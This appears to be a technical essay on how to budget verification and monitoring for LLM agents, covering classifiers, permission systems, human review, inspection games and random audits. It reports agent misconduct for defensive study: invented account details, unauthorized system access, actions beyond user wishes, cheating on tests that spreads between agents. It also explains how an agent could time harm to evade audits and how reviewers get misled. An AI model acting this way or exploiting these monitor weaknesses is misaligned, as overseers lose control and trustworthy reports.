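A verifier that was reliable in testing may become unreliable during a run. For example, a test runner might start skipping tests while still reporting success. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models this problem together with errors that later steps inherit from earlier ones.

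In their model, each piece of work builds on the one before. A new error enters with probability g, and a check catches an inherited one with probability r. If m is the chance that the current piece is wrong, the chance for the next piece is g + (1 − g)(1 − r)m. Over a long run, this settles at

m = g/(g + r − gr)

With g at 1% and no checks, every piece is eventually wrong. If checks catch 80% of inherited errors, about 1.25% of pieces are wrong, however long the run. Even a perfect check leaves 1% of pieces wrong, because it examines only what the agent inherited, not its new work.

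This is much more optimistic than the 62% success rate in the running example, because every later check has an independent chance of catching an old error. But if a verifier has a blind spot and can't recognise the mistaken price unit at step 10, it will probably miss it at step 50 too.

Anand and Singh model degradation as a cheap test switching between a healthy and a degraded state that the operator can't see. The operator gets only a noisy warning signal, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the test has degraded, and chooses between the cheap test, more expensive checks and no check.

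Suppose inherited errors would waste ten steps on average if uncaught. The test takes one step of work and catches 90% of them when healthy but 20% when degraded. A reviewer takes three steps and always catches 80%. The expected total of checking and wasted work is two steps for a healthy test, nine for a degraded one, and five for the reviewer. The operator should switch to the reviewer once the probability that the test is degraded passes 43%.

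Adapting to the warning doesn't help if the warning is equally likely in both states, and so carries no information, or if the same choice is best in both states. For example, if the reviewer took eight steps of work instead of three, using it would take an expected ten steps in total. The test would then be the better choice even when degraded, so the operator could ignore the warnings.

Under the model, a better verifier is worth using if the extra work it requires is no more than the expected loss from inherited errors multiplied by the increase in the catch rate. In this example, each extra ten percentage points in the catch rate is worth one step of work.

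Anand and Singh tested these results only in simulations with invented error rates and prices. When the warning appeared at 2% of steps with a healthy tool and 30% with a degraded one, the probability of degradation took about five steps to reach 90%. At equal spending, choosing checks adaptively beat the best fixed mixture when the warning was informative and the best check differed between healthy and degraded states. The simple switching rule requires that checks don't affect later errors or warnings, but in an agent run, catching an error changes the work that follows. An operator could check for degradation more directly by occasionally giving the test runner a program that should fail.

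### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Rejecting a bad action helps only if the agent then finds a good one. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after rejections on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench. A verifier checked each action before the agent carried it out. The agent could revise a rejected action, but after three rejections in one turn it carried out the latest version anyway. The same small model planned, acted and verified.

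The researchers counted a success as safe only if the agent broke none of the company's procedures, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing an order. The table compares an agent without a verifier with one whose verifier had the rules in its prompt.

| Model and tasks | Success, without and with | Safe success, without and with | Tokens with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 23.3% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 2.8 times |
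| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 21.5% | 0.0%, 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 25.3% | 0.7%, 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 5.5% | 2.6%, 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The "tax" was mainly in tokens, and success rates changed little. Verification slowed GPT-OSS-20B at first on the airline tasks, where it had solved 9.3% after five turns with the verifier and 16.0% without it, but by turn 15 the two rates were almost equal. Allowing longer runs didn't make them safer. In a separate test on the retail tasks, doubling the limit from 15 turns to 30 raised success from 3.2% to 5.2%, but extending it to 80 added nothing more, and safe success stayed near zero throughout.

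Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's forbidden retail actions. But their audit found invented customer or order details in 93.7% of the same model's retail runs, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. The verifier probably did not flag many of these inventions as violations. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345 and got into an account.

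Retries also helped less than the formula for q assumes, because they weren't independent. In 28 runs, the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded. More retries would probably have repeated the mistake. Sah and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a program that blocks any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool result. It would target the most common violation without relying on the model's judgment.

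Dantas and colleagues conclude from this study that blocked agents look for other ways around the rules, so safety checks should cover whole plans. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because nobody has replicated the study. Both models were also small, and stronger agents may recover better.

### Repairs that damage correct work

Many systems respond to a rejection by asking the agent to repair its work, which is risky when most rejected work is right. With the verifier from the start of this section, 9.5% of all proposed steps are right but rejected and 4% are wrong and rejected, so about 70% of rejected steps are right.

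Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, calculate when a repair is worthwhile. Let y be the probability that the current work is right, f the chance that a repair fixes wrong work, and d the chance that it damages right work. One more repair changes the probability of being right by (1 − y)f − yd. The operator should therefore repair only if

y < f/(f + d)

Wu and colleagues measured f and d for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on school arithmetic problems. Under normal conditions, the model fixed 42% of wrong answers and damaged 2% of right ones, so repair was worthwhile when an answer was less than 95% likely to be right. In a stress test, they altered the repairer's copy of the problem. The model then fixed 32% of wrong answers and damaged 79% of right ones, so repair was worthwhile only when an answer was less than 29% likely to be right.

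If a rejected step has a 70% chance of being right, repairing it raises that chance to 81% with the normal rates but lowers it to 25% with the stress-test rates. Rolling back and starting the step again gives a 95% chance if the new attempt is independent, so it would be better than repair in both cases.

Their method, VRR-Stop, estimates y from eight verifier votes per round and stops when another repair would be expected to do harm.

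| Conditions | No repair | Five repairs | VRR-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% |
| Altered problem | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% |

VRR-Stop avoided the collapse, but in the stress test its advantage over making no repairs could be due to chance. The gain of 60.6 percentage points in the paper's abstract is measured against five forced repairs with a corrupted problem statement. Under normal conditions, five repairs worked better than VRR-Stop.

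A better verifier didn't prevent the damage when repairs continued regardless of its verdicts. In another arithmetic test, the verifier's false alarm and miss rates added up to only about 20%, and five repairs still lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%. The verifier can show when to stop repairing, but it doesn't make the repairer more reliable.

VRR-Stop fails when the votes carry almost no information. With Llama-3-8B as both agent and verifier, and the same alteration to the problem, the verifier accepted right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. VRR-Stop ended at 22.3% accuracy, compared with 80.3% without repair. For such cases, Wu and colleagues suggest keeping the original answer unless a revision gets at least five more of the eight votes than the original did. This rule reached 79.3%. With Qwen2.5-3B under normal conditions, it reached 81.0%, so the high threshold lost about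 half the benefit of five repairs.

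## Cheap checks on every step, costly checks on a few

A verifier too unreliable to reject work on its own may still be good enough to choose what a better verifier should check. Several large companies monitor their models this way. Fixed rules, a test or a small classifier check every step, and a stronger model or a person checks only the steps the first layer flags.

### What two layers cost and catch

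Suppose the first layer uses c₁ steps of work for each step it examines, the second uses c₂, and the first passes on a share f of all steps. The average cost per step is then

c₁ + f × c₂

The first layer passes on the bad steps it detects and the sound steps it wrongly flags. If e is the per-step error rate, d₁ the first layer's detection rate and a₁ its false alarm rate, then the fraction of steps it passes on is f = e × d₁ + (1 − e) × a₁. When errors are rare, most of the steps it passes on are sound, so f depends mainly on a₁.

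The system stops a bad step only if both layers flag it. Overall detection is therefore d₁ × d₂, where d₁ is the share of bad steps the first layer flags and d₂ is the share of those that the second layer also flags. False alarm rates multiply in the same way. Detection is higher when the two layers tend to catch the same errors. If a flag from either layer were enough to stop a step, this overlap would lower detection, because the layers would also tend to miss the same errors.

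In the running example, a check takes four steps of work. Suppose that verifier catches 90% of the bad steps it receives and flags 5% of the sound ones, and that a small classifier screens each step first for 0.05 steps of work. The operator can make the classifier more or less suspicious:

| Bad steps the classifier flags | Sound steps the classifier flags | Steps passed on | Checking work over 200 steps | Overall detection | Overall false alarms |
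|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 3% | 32 steps | 72% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 10% | 11% | 97 steps | 86% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 30% | 31% | 256 steps | 89% | 1.5% |
| No classifier | – | 100% | 800 steps | 90% | 5% |

Many false alarms from the classifier are acceptable because each one only leads to a second check. With the settings in the second row, the two layers catch 95% of what the verifier would catch alone, with about an eighth of the work. That is still twice the work of checking every 20 steps, so screening every step makes most sense when some actions need a check before they happen.

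Anthropic has published enough figures to test the formula. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that screen conversations with Claude for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one version, a small model screened all traffic and passed about 10% to a second model that used three times as much compute per check. If running the second model on all traffic would take 1 unit of compute, this version takes 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The small model accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share in the paper. It used most of the compute because it ran on all the traffic.

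The researchers then replaced the small model with a probe that reads Claude's internal activity, which Claude computes anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic passed on, the formula gives a total of 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure. Cunningham and colleagues also report a roughly eightfold reduction. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at about 1%.

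The system that used less compute was also harder to defeat. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness, a lower rate than for any earlier version. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. When the probe passes a conversation to the larger model, the final score is a weighted average of their scores, so the system keeps the probe's evidence.

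### Holding an action or reviewing it afterwards

A check can hold an action until the verifier approves it, or it can review the action while the agent carries on. The better choice depends mostly on whether the system can undo the action.

Suppose a check takes as long as four of the agent's steps. Holding each action until its check finishes delays the run by four steps. If the agent carries on during the check, it wastes four steps only when the verifier rejects the action. With a 1% error rate, a 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false alarm rate, the verifier rejects 1.4% of actions, so the average waste is 0.06 steps per action. Reviewing afterwards therefore loses far less time when the system can fully undo the action.

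Holding an irreversible action gives the verifier a 0.9% chance of preventing the harm, so the four-step delay is worthwhile if the harm equals more than about 440 steps of work. The bad deployment in the earlier example did as much damage as 5,000 wasted steps, so holding deployments is worthwhile.

The actions that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, holds by default are a reasonable starting list. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, they include:

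- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- deploying to customers or pushing code directly to a shared main branch
- running code from untrusted sources
- changing resources that the agent did not create
- disabling logs or altering the agent's own permissions

An agent could reverse some of these actions, such as switching off a log. But a later review relies on that log, so the operator should hold any action that would prevent the review from working. Actions that could expose a secret also need a check beforehand, because deleting a published password doesn't make it secret again.

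Checks on edits to files inside a project can usually wait, since version control keeps the old versions. One check can cover many edits just before the agent's work is merged into the main code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recommend automated code review as one check on finished output, alongside monitoring of the agent's actions and reasoning.

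Meta uses a layered system to review code changes. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year while reviewers' capacity stayed flat. Meta's automatic reviewer, RADAR, examined more than 535,000 changes and accepted about 62% of them. The accepted changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. However, RADAR selects changes by risk, so the ones it accepted would probably have caused fewer incidents under human review too.

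### Checking algebra while a model reasons

Some checks are so fast that the agent can keep working while they run and lose almost no work if a step fails. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) built one for mathematical reasoning in *Catch It Where It Happens*. As a model writes, a program looks for completed equations, substitutes sample values for the variables and compares the two sides. It skips definitions and equations that the model is trying to solve.

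If the sides differ, the program deletes whatever the model has written since the faulty line and adds a note that the line is wrong, often with the two conflicting values. The model then continues. Each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needs no model call. The program deleted an average of between 1.4 and 15.6 tokens per answer.

Elimelech and colleagues tested this on 2,700 algebra and calculus problems with three open models, running each problem five times with the checks and five times without.

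| Model | Correct without checks | Correct with checks | Fewer wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 1.8% |

The models used 6% to 7% more tokens, mostly to redo the faulty steps. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points among answers where the program found an error and hardly changed among the rest. For the largest model, about 82% of the gain came from problems it solved on some attempts but not others. The note marks the faulty step, which helps only if the model can do that step correctly.

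The program examines each equation on its own, so it can't detect a misread question, a poor strategy or a false premise behind correct algebra. It takes little compute and is a good first check for small slips, but the operator needs another verifier for the assumptions behind the equations.

### Permission systems for coding agents

Claude Code originally asked the user before each command or file change. In its automatic mode, it decides most of these requests without the user. Reading files, searching and editing files inside the project go ahead without a model check. A classifier examines most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. According to Anthropic's documentation, an organisation's rules run before the classifier and can forbid an action or require a person's approval.

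The classifier has two stages. In the first, a model answers yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. The second reading takes less computation than a fresh one would because the system reuses most of the computation from the first.

Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

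| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unwanted actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first stage catches 93.4% of the unwanted actions, and the two stages together catch 83%, so the second stage must catch about 89% of those it receives. It misses the rest but removes 95% of the false alarms. With only 52 real cases, the overall miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

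In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history. It is hard to write a fixed rule for what a user has approved, and changes to the classifier's instructions did more harm than good.

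The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. This prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action. It also keeps out *prompt injections*, instructions an attacker hides in a web page or file for the agent to read. Adding the omitted text made the classifier worse at catching unwanted actions. But without that text, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

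Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the classifier has a 55% chance of wrongly blocking at least one of 200 sound actions if its mistakes are independent. Claude Code therefore lets the agent try another approach after a block. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run at that point if no user is present. Most false alarms lead to one retry instead of ending the run.

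The first layer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't reach the internet. A second agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that this reviewer can approve low-risk requests and riskier ones that the user has clearly authorised.

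*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the system with 10,000 agent actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The automatic reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. At these rates, a 200-step run would interrupt the user about 14 times if a person had to approve every request, but the automatic reviewer would reduce this to about one interruption every 17 runs.

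In tests on artificial cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injections. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the companies used different cases. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands and warn that it can't guarantee security. Neither company's description of its system includes the delay per action, so an operator would have to measure it before using similar checks in a fast-moving task.

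### Later results from automatic mode

In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions that the company's safety system flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't overall rates of harm.

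A test by the safety company Apollo Research is more useful for improving such a system. Apollo inserted attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A program can look up such facts with little compute, so an operator should try supplying them before switching to a larger classifier.

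In another outside test, three Claude models in automatic mode each faced 720 prompt-injection attempts, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the models ran without permission checks, so the test was too easy to show how much protection automatic mode added.

### Monitoring whole runs at OpenAI

Permission checks on single actions can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of existing run-time monitors cover only single steps or short stretches of work. A check at the edge of a sandbox misses whatever happens inside the sandbox, and it fails if the agent finds an unguarded way out.

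OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a July 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Its safety report for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring complete runs, including the model's written reasoning. OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation before anyone in the company can use a model, which holds up a whole deployment rather than a single action.

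The new monitoring adds about 20% to compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That is far more than the 1% for Anthropic's misuse classifiers, where a first layer that needs almost no extra compute helps keep the overhead low. In the running example, 20% of the compute for a 200-step task would allow ten checks, close to the 12 that the square-root rule uses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring alongside sandboxes and safeguards that block actions, so the company doesn't rely on later review alone.

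### How carefully people review

Human review is usually the most expensive check, and it may also be a weak one if people have to approve every action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives stronger evidence. During a coding session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so engineers may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

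The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those. If a person also read everything the classifier allowed, overall detection would rise only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If a person instead had the final say on everything the classifier blocked, and read no more carefully than these testers did, detection would fall to 13%. A warning from the classifier would probably make people read more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

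Too many prompts can also lead people to turn the checks off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users who allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything. Asking for approval at every step may therefore protect an operator less than asking rarely.

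Experienced users seem to move from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study. Interrupting works well for a mistaken edit but may come too late to prevent a deletion.

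Holding only irreversible actions for approval would require few prompts. tianpan.co's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in production* reports that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, or fewer than two in an average 200-step run. The operator would still need a reliable way to recognise these actions, and their share may be higher in work such as database administration.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. Some plan rejections must reflect a change of mind or taste, so 39% isn't a detection rate. But a plan affects many later steps, and Wang and colleagues traced over half of their failed runs to the plan, the task description or the stopping rule. If a person can make only one or two checks in a run, reading the plan before work starts is probably a better use of their time than approving routine commands.

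## Auditing agents that may misbehave deliberately

Operators choose verifiers and thresholds using detection rates measured on past mistakes. This works for accidental mistakes, because future ones will probably resemble past ones. But an agent that misbehaves deliberately may do so only once in a run, at a step it chooses, while the rest of its work is good.

Sequential tests then have very little evidence to accumulate. The verifier in the earlier examples flags 2% of the steps in a sound run, or an average of 4 in 200. If one step is harmful and the verifier has a 20% chance of flagging it, the average rises to 4.2. Even if the verifier were certain to flag that step, the average would be only 5. A single flag adds 2.3 to the CUSUM total, half the amount needed to trigger an alarm.

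E-valuator's limit on false alarms would still hold if an agent misbehaved deliberately, because it depends only on the scores of successful runs. Wald's lower threshold and the simple rule that Schirmer and colleagues tested both depend on the scores of bad runs, so their limits on misses would not apply to deliberate failures if the operator learned those scores from accidental ones.

E-valuator's labels can also mislead, because an agent can reach the right answer and still do harm along the way, like the one that deleted the only copy of an experiment. If the training data label such runs as successes, the test will learn to accept them. Gates that trigger on uncertainty have a similar weakness, since an agent can be confident about a harmful action.

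### Inspection games

Arms control researchers studied a similar problem in the 1960s. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) asks how to spread a limited number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. This was an early *inspection game*, a model in which an inspector checks for violations and the other player chooses when to commit them. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) describes the players as a customs inspector and a smuggler. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses in accounting, insurance and environmental protection, and treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which one side can manipulate the data.

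In the smallest interesting case, an agent has two steps at which it could do harm, and the operator can check only one of them. The agent can see whether the operator has used the check. Harm that succeeds counts as −1 for the operator, harm that the operator catches counts as +1, and no harm counts as 0. The operator's results depend on what happens at the first step:

| First step | Agent behaves | Agent does harm |
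|---|---|---|
| Operator checks | −1 | +1 |
| Operator waits | 0 | −1 |

The top left entry is −1 because the operator has no check left, so the agent can do harm at the second step without being caught. The entry below it is 0 because the agent knows the operator will check the second step, so it does no harm there.

Any fixed plan fails, with a result of −1, if the agent knows it. If the operator always checks the first step, the agent misbehaves on the second, and if the operator always waits until the second, the agent misbehaves on the first.

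Suppose instead that the operator checks the first step with probability p. If the agent does harm there, the average result is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If it waits, the average is −p. The agent will choose whichever is worse for the operator, so the operator does best by making the two averages equal. This gives p = 1/3 and an average result of −1/3 whatever the agent does. Checking with probability 1/2 would be worse, because the agent would wait and the average would be −1/2. The operator should usually save the check, since an unused check also protects the second step.

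If the agent couldn't see whether the operator had used the check, the operator could raise the average to 0 by tossing a coin to decide whether to use it. This is another reason not to tell an agent about its verifier, besides the drop in performance that Zou and colleagues observed.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves the game for any number of steps and checks. With the payoffs above, n steps left and m checks, the operator should check the next step with probability

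s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m)

where s(n, m) is the number of ways to choose at most m of n steps. For 200 steps and 20 checks, this is 9.9% at the first step, almost the same as picking 20 steps at random. Simple random sampling is therefore close to the best plan for a long run in which every step could do equal harm.

von Stengel also allows several violations with different rewards. For example, someone might steal nuclear material in stages, with the greatest reward for the theft that completes a bomb. The best inspection schedule turns out not to depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so the inspector doesn't need to know. The proof assumes that inspections are perfect, that a caught violation ends the game, and that its penalty is proportional to the reward it would have brought.

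An inspector can do even better by committing to the random schedule in advance. In a version where a caught violation is bad for both sides, the inspectee then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. An operator could therefore announce how often audits happen, but not which steps they will cover. If the operator audits each step with a fixed probability, the agent also never knows that the checks have run out. The number of audits would vary, usually between 4 and 16 in a 200-step run with a 5% audit rate.

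### When some steps could do more harm

Deliberate harm changes which steps an operator should check, most clearly when an error would waste more work at some steps than at others. Suppose an error would waste 100 steps of work at one point in a run and 50 at another, and the operator has one perfect check. If honest errors are equally likely at both points, the operator should always check the first. But an agent that was trying to do harm and could predict this would act at the second point and waste 50 steps.

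If the operator checks the first point two thirds of the time and the second point one third of the time, the expected loss is 33 steps wherever the agent misbehaves. The more dangerous point still gets more checks, but the agent risks being caught at either.

The operator should check an action every time if it could do far more damage than the rest, and use random audits only for ordinary steps. In the earlier example, a verifier that catches 80% of attempted bad deployments still leaves an expected loss of 1,000 steps per attempt, fifty times the loss from an unchecked edit.

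### What random audits catch

An inspector, according to Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, wants to deter violations and, if that fails, to detect them as reliably and as early as possible. Suppose an operator audits each step with probability r, and an audit of a bad step detects it with probability s. Each bad step then has a probability rs of detection. If the agent takes m bad steps and the audits are independent, the chance of catching at least one is

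1 − (1 − rs)ᵐ

The table uses a detection rate of 80%.

| Share of steps audited | 1 bad step | 5 bad steps | 20 bad steps | 75 bad steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 18% | 56% | 95% |
| 20% | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99% |
| 50% | 40% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100% | 80% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

An agent can spread its bad steps over many runs. If it misbehaves once in every ten runs, auditing 5% of steps has a 95% chance of catching it within 750 runs. On average, 24 bad steps go unnoticed before the first detection. That number may be acceptable for an agent that skips tests or pads its reports, but not for one that leaks customer data.

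Random audits can therefore expose and discourage repeated misconduct, but they do little to protect against a single irreversible act. Even auditing every step would miss one in five bad steps here.

Deterrence also depends on the penalty. At a 4% chance of detection, an agent gains on average from causing harm unless its loss if caught is more than 24 times its gain from success. It isn't clear what would count as a penalty for a language model, or whether the model would take it into account. The detection figures in the table don't depend on whether a penalty deters the model.

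These figures hold only if the verifier has no fixed blind spot. If it always misses one in five kinds of harm and always catches the rest, auditing 5% of steps has a 78% rather than 95% chance of catching an agent that repeats the same kind of harm 75 times. More audits could not raise this chance above 80%.

### Searching every record for rare incidents

When bad events are very rare, a quick search of every record works much better than a careful audit of a few. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The cases are therefore poor evidence of deliberate deceit, but they show how hard it can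 be to find a rare event.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The search that selected those transcripts had missed some that also involved internet access, and in August 2026 Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed transcripts. It then ran a simple scan for signs of internet access on about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

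If reviewers caught 80% of the misbehaviour in the transcripts they read, a random audit of 5% of the transcripts would have had only a 15% chance of finding any of the four. The two-stage search gave Claude 2% of the transcripts to review and found all four. But it worked because the investigators knew what to look for. Random audits can also find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to search for.

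### Comparison with trusted monitoring

In trusted monitoring, a trusted monitor scores actions for suspiciousness, and the operator sends the most suspicious ones to a stronger check or a person. The table compares this method with random audits and with sequential tests, including change detection.

| | Sequential tests | Random audits | Trusted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assumed | Honest errors that leave repeated evidence | Repeated misconduct at steps the agent may choose | Deliberate harm, possibly in a single action |
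| Unit checked | The run so far | A random sample of steps | Each action, often with its context |
| Use of the budget | Checks continue until the evidence reaches a threshold | A fixed share of steps | A cheap score for every action and costly reviews for a few |
| Guarantee | A limit on false alarms, if sound runs resemble past ones | A known chance of catching m bad steps, if the detection rate holds | A limit on the number of reviews, but none on misses |
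| Main weakness | One bad step adds little evidence | A single act usually escapes | The monitor may not recognise the harm |

In practice, catching a single harmful action mainly requires the operator to combine the verifier's suspicion scores differently. A sequential test lets a pass offset an earlier flag, which is sensible if the flag is probably noise. To catch one harmful action, each high score has to count by itself, however good the rest of the run looks. The operator can use the same verifier for both purposes by keeping its individual scores as well as the running total.

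Treating every high score as important produces many false alarms. Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 0.5% of harmless ones. Only about one flag in 550 would mark a harmful action, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that few people reading those flags would stay alert. This is a good reason to have a stronger model check flags before they reach human reviewers, and to test the reviewers occasionally with known bad actions.

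The trusted model is often weaker than the agent, so it may not understand what an action would do. Its errors may overlap less with the agent's, as with the small judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, but this helps little if it can't understand the agent's actions.

### How much a clean record proves

If monitoring finds nothing, the agent may be safe or the monitoring may have missed something. Suppose an operator audits N randomly chosen steps and finds no harm. With 95% confidence, the share of harmful steps is below about 3/(Ns), where s is the probability that an audit detects a harmful step. After 1,000 clean audits with 80% detection, this limit is about 0.37%, or three harmful steps in every four 200-step runs. At the same detection rate, showing that fewer than one step in 100,000 is harmful would take about 375,000 clean audits.

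Even that calculation requires the true detection rate for deliberate harm, which nobody can measure by testing on honest mistakes. A clean record is good evidence that obvious misbehaviour is uncommon, but much weaker evidence that rare or unfamiliar misbehaviour is absent.

After reviewing an Anthropic safety report, METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible. But METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. It also worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make the results less informative. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

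Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers reversible and irreversible threats separately, and distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version gave them the impression that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

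METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. If METR is right about why the risk is low, an operator can't assume that monitoring that has been adequate so far will be enough for more capable agents.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

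The random-audit formula can use evidence from many runs, but agents that share files or messages can copy one another's misconduct. Vaid (2026) studied this copying in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code to satisfy particular tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test by writing such code.

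Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The effect varied between models. In a separate experiment, Vaid changed the number of accepted cheats in the record:

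| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is probably so high because the agents knew the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, that information alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

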